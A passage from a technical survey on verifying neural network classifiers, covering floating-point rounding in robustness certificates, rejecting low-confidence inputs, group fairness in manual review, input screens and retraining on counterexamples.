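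| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Allowing for rounding only slightly reduces the number of certified inputs, except on CIFAR-10. The rounding bounds grow with the overall size of the input, which is large for CIFAR-10 relative to the certified distance. The network's size is not the cause, since the 62-class character network has the same design. With 64-bit numbers, allowing for rounding does not reduce the number of certified inputs, but with 16-bit numbers the method certifies none.

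Murray's certifier is also much faster because it computes the norms with ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that produced these results.

The guarantee assumes that the computer rounds every operation in the standard way. Murray's theory does not yet cover hardware that combines several operations before rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in 64-bit it gives 1. Changing the order of the operations can also change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect their computing environment and misbehave only in certain ones. A useful certificate should therefore specify the number format, software and hardware as well as the weights.

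### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A guarantee with a confidence threshold is useful only if the system treats answers below the threshold differently, for example by rejecting them or sending them to a person.

The figures below show what rejection can achieve if each system accepts only the inputs that pass the check for rounding with measurements. They follow from Murray's certified rates and accuracies.

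| Network's task | Accuracy without rejection | Inputs accepted | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Rejected inputs that were correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 71% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1% | 83.0% | 95.3% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 33.0% | 83.5% | 45% |
| HIGGS | 71.9% | 81.6% | 75.9% | 54% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.1% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 56% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.6% | 76.2% | 91.9% | 57% |

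Rejection raises accuracy on every task, but many certified predictions are still wrong. On HIGGS, nearly a quarter of the accepted predictions are stable mistakes. On five of the six tasks, more than half of the rejected answers were right (last column). This is a small loss for HIGGS, because guessing between its two classes would be right about half the time.

These figures come from test sets, so a deployed system needs its own measurements. For the HAR certificate, this means recording, for each activity, how often real readings produce a confidence above 0.9. If the network is almost never that confident about "standing", the certificate covers little of that activity, even if the share of readings it covers overall is high.

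An attacker can also use rejection to disrupt a system. The two-sided property allows a small change to push a confident answer below the threshold, so the attacker could send many slightly altered inputs and overwhelm the people who review rejected inputs.

### Who bears the cost of rejection

The overall rejection rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a bank sends 8% of 9,000 applicants from a large group to manual review, and 40% of 1,000 applicants from a small one. The overall rate is only 11.2%, but people in the small group are five times as likely to face a delay. This could happen if the network is less confident about them because its training data contained few people like them.

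A fairness certificate doesn't rule out differences in confidence between people who get the same class. Suppose a classifier labels a man a "good risk" with a confidence of 0.92 and an otherwise identical woman the same with a confidence of 0.88. They get the same class, so the pair satisfies even exact fairness. But if loans are approved automatically only above a confidence of 0.9, the man gets a loan immediately and the woman has to wait for a review.

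The remedy is to verify the whole decision process, with "send to a person" treated as a third class. A verifier can then check whether changing only the sensitive attribute ever changes the outcome. A classifier that ignores the attribute passes this test because it gives the same confidence to two applicants who differ only in that attribute.

### Screening unfamiliar inputs

Confidence alone is a poor test of whether an input resembles the training data, because networks can assign high confidence to noise. Developers can add a filter that rejects inputs unlike that data, but the filter is itself a classifier and makes mistakes.

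When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a larger share of a screen's rejections are mistakes. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a screen rejects 95% of those but also 2% of familiar inputs. Out of a million inputs, it rejects 950 unfamiliar ones and 19,980 familiar ones, so about 95% of its rejections are mistakes. It also accepts the other 50 unfamiliar inputs. An attacker who can test inputs against the screen will look for unfamiliar inputs that it accepts.

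An input screen is most useful if it enforces exactly the condition in the proof. For example, *VeriFlow* defines plausible inputs by running a flow backwards and checking the size of the result. A deployed system could accept only inputs that pass the same check. The robustness guarantee would then hold for every accepted input, even if the flow modeled real data poorly, though a poor flow would cause unnecessary rejections.

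If the proof and the deployed screen define "plausible" differently, an input can pass the screen without being covered by the proof. Even if the definitions match, passing the screen doesn't make a prediction correct. A density-based screen can also reject an entire small group of real people whose records are unlike most others.

Some conditions, such as the speed range in the collision-avoidance proof, don't need a learned screen. A speed sensor can also be wrong, but engineers can test it much more directly than they can test a model of which images are plausible.

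### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterexamples can also be used to improve the network, but someone first has to decide the correct label for each one. If an altered digit looks like the class the network chose, training the network on the original label would teach it a mistake.

The nine classifiers that Afzal and colleagues used as judges were sometimes wrong. In the hand check for one network, 13 of the 48 counterexamples where the classifiers had judged the network's answer reasonable were real errors, and the answer was reasonable in 44 of the 647 they had judged to be errors. Automatic labelling would therefore have put some wrong labels into the training data.

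Afzal and colleagues also narrowed the verifier's search. If the nine classifiers gave 1 and 7 as possible labels for the original image, the verifier looked only for altered versions that the network classified as something else. For the same network, this reduced the share of unhelpful counterexamples from about 11% to about 3%. They did not test whether retraining on the remaining counterexamples improves the network.

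Violations of plain robustness at the decision boundary are poor training examples, because retraining can only move the boundary. More useful examples are pairs of inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes with high confidence, and pairs where the decision changes only because of a sensitive attribute. For an image of static, the best training target is low confidence in every class.

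Repairing one violation can create another. When Zhou and colleagues trained their test networks to resist attacks, correcting new failures often undid earlier corrections. They got better results by also training on failures from the most recent 300 rounds. Their task was unusually hard because they were also teaching the networks to make the hidden errors, but keeping old counterexamples is a sensible precaution in ordinary retraining too.

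Violations can remain even after a search stops finding them. Strong attacks with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each missed Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples. Only a verifier can show that a repair worked everywhere in the input set, and it has to check the new weights from scratch because the old certificate applies only to the old weights.

The developer also has to measure the acceptance rate again after retraining, which can remove every confident violation simply by making the network less confident. The new certificate may then cover fewer real inputs than the old one.
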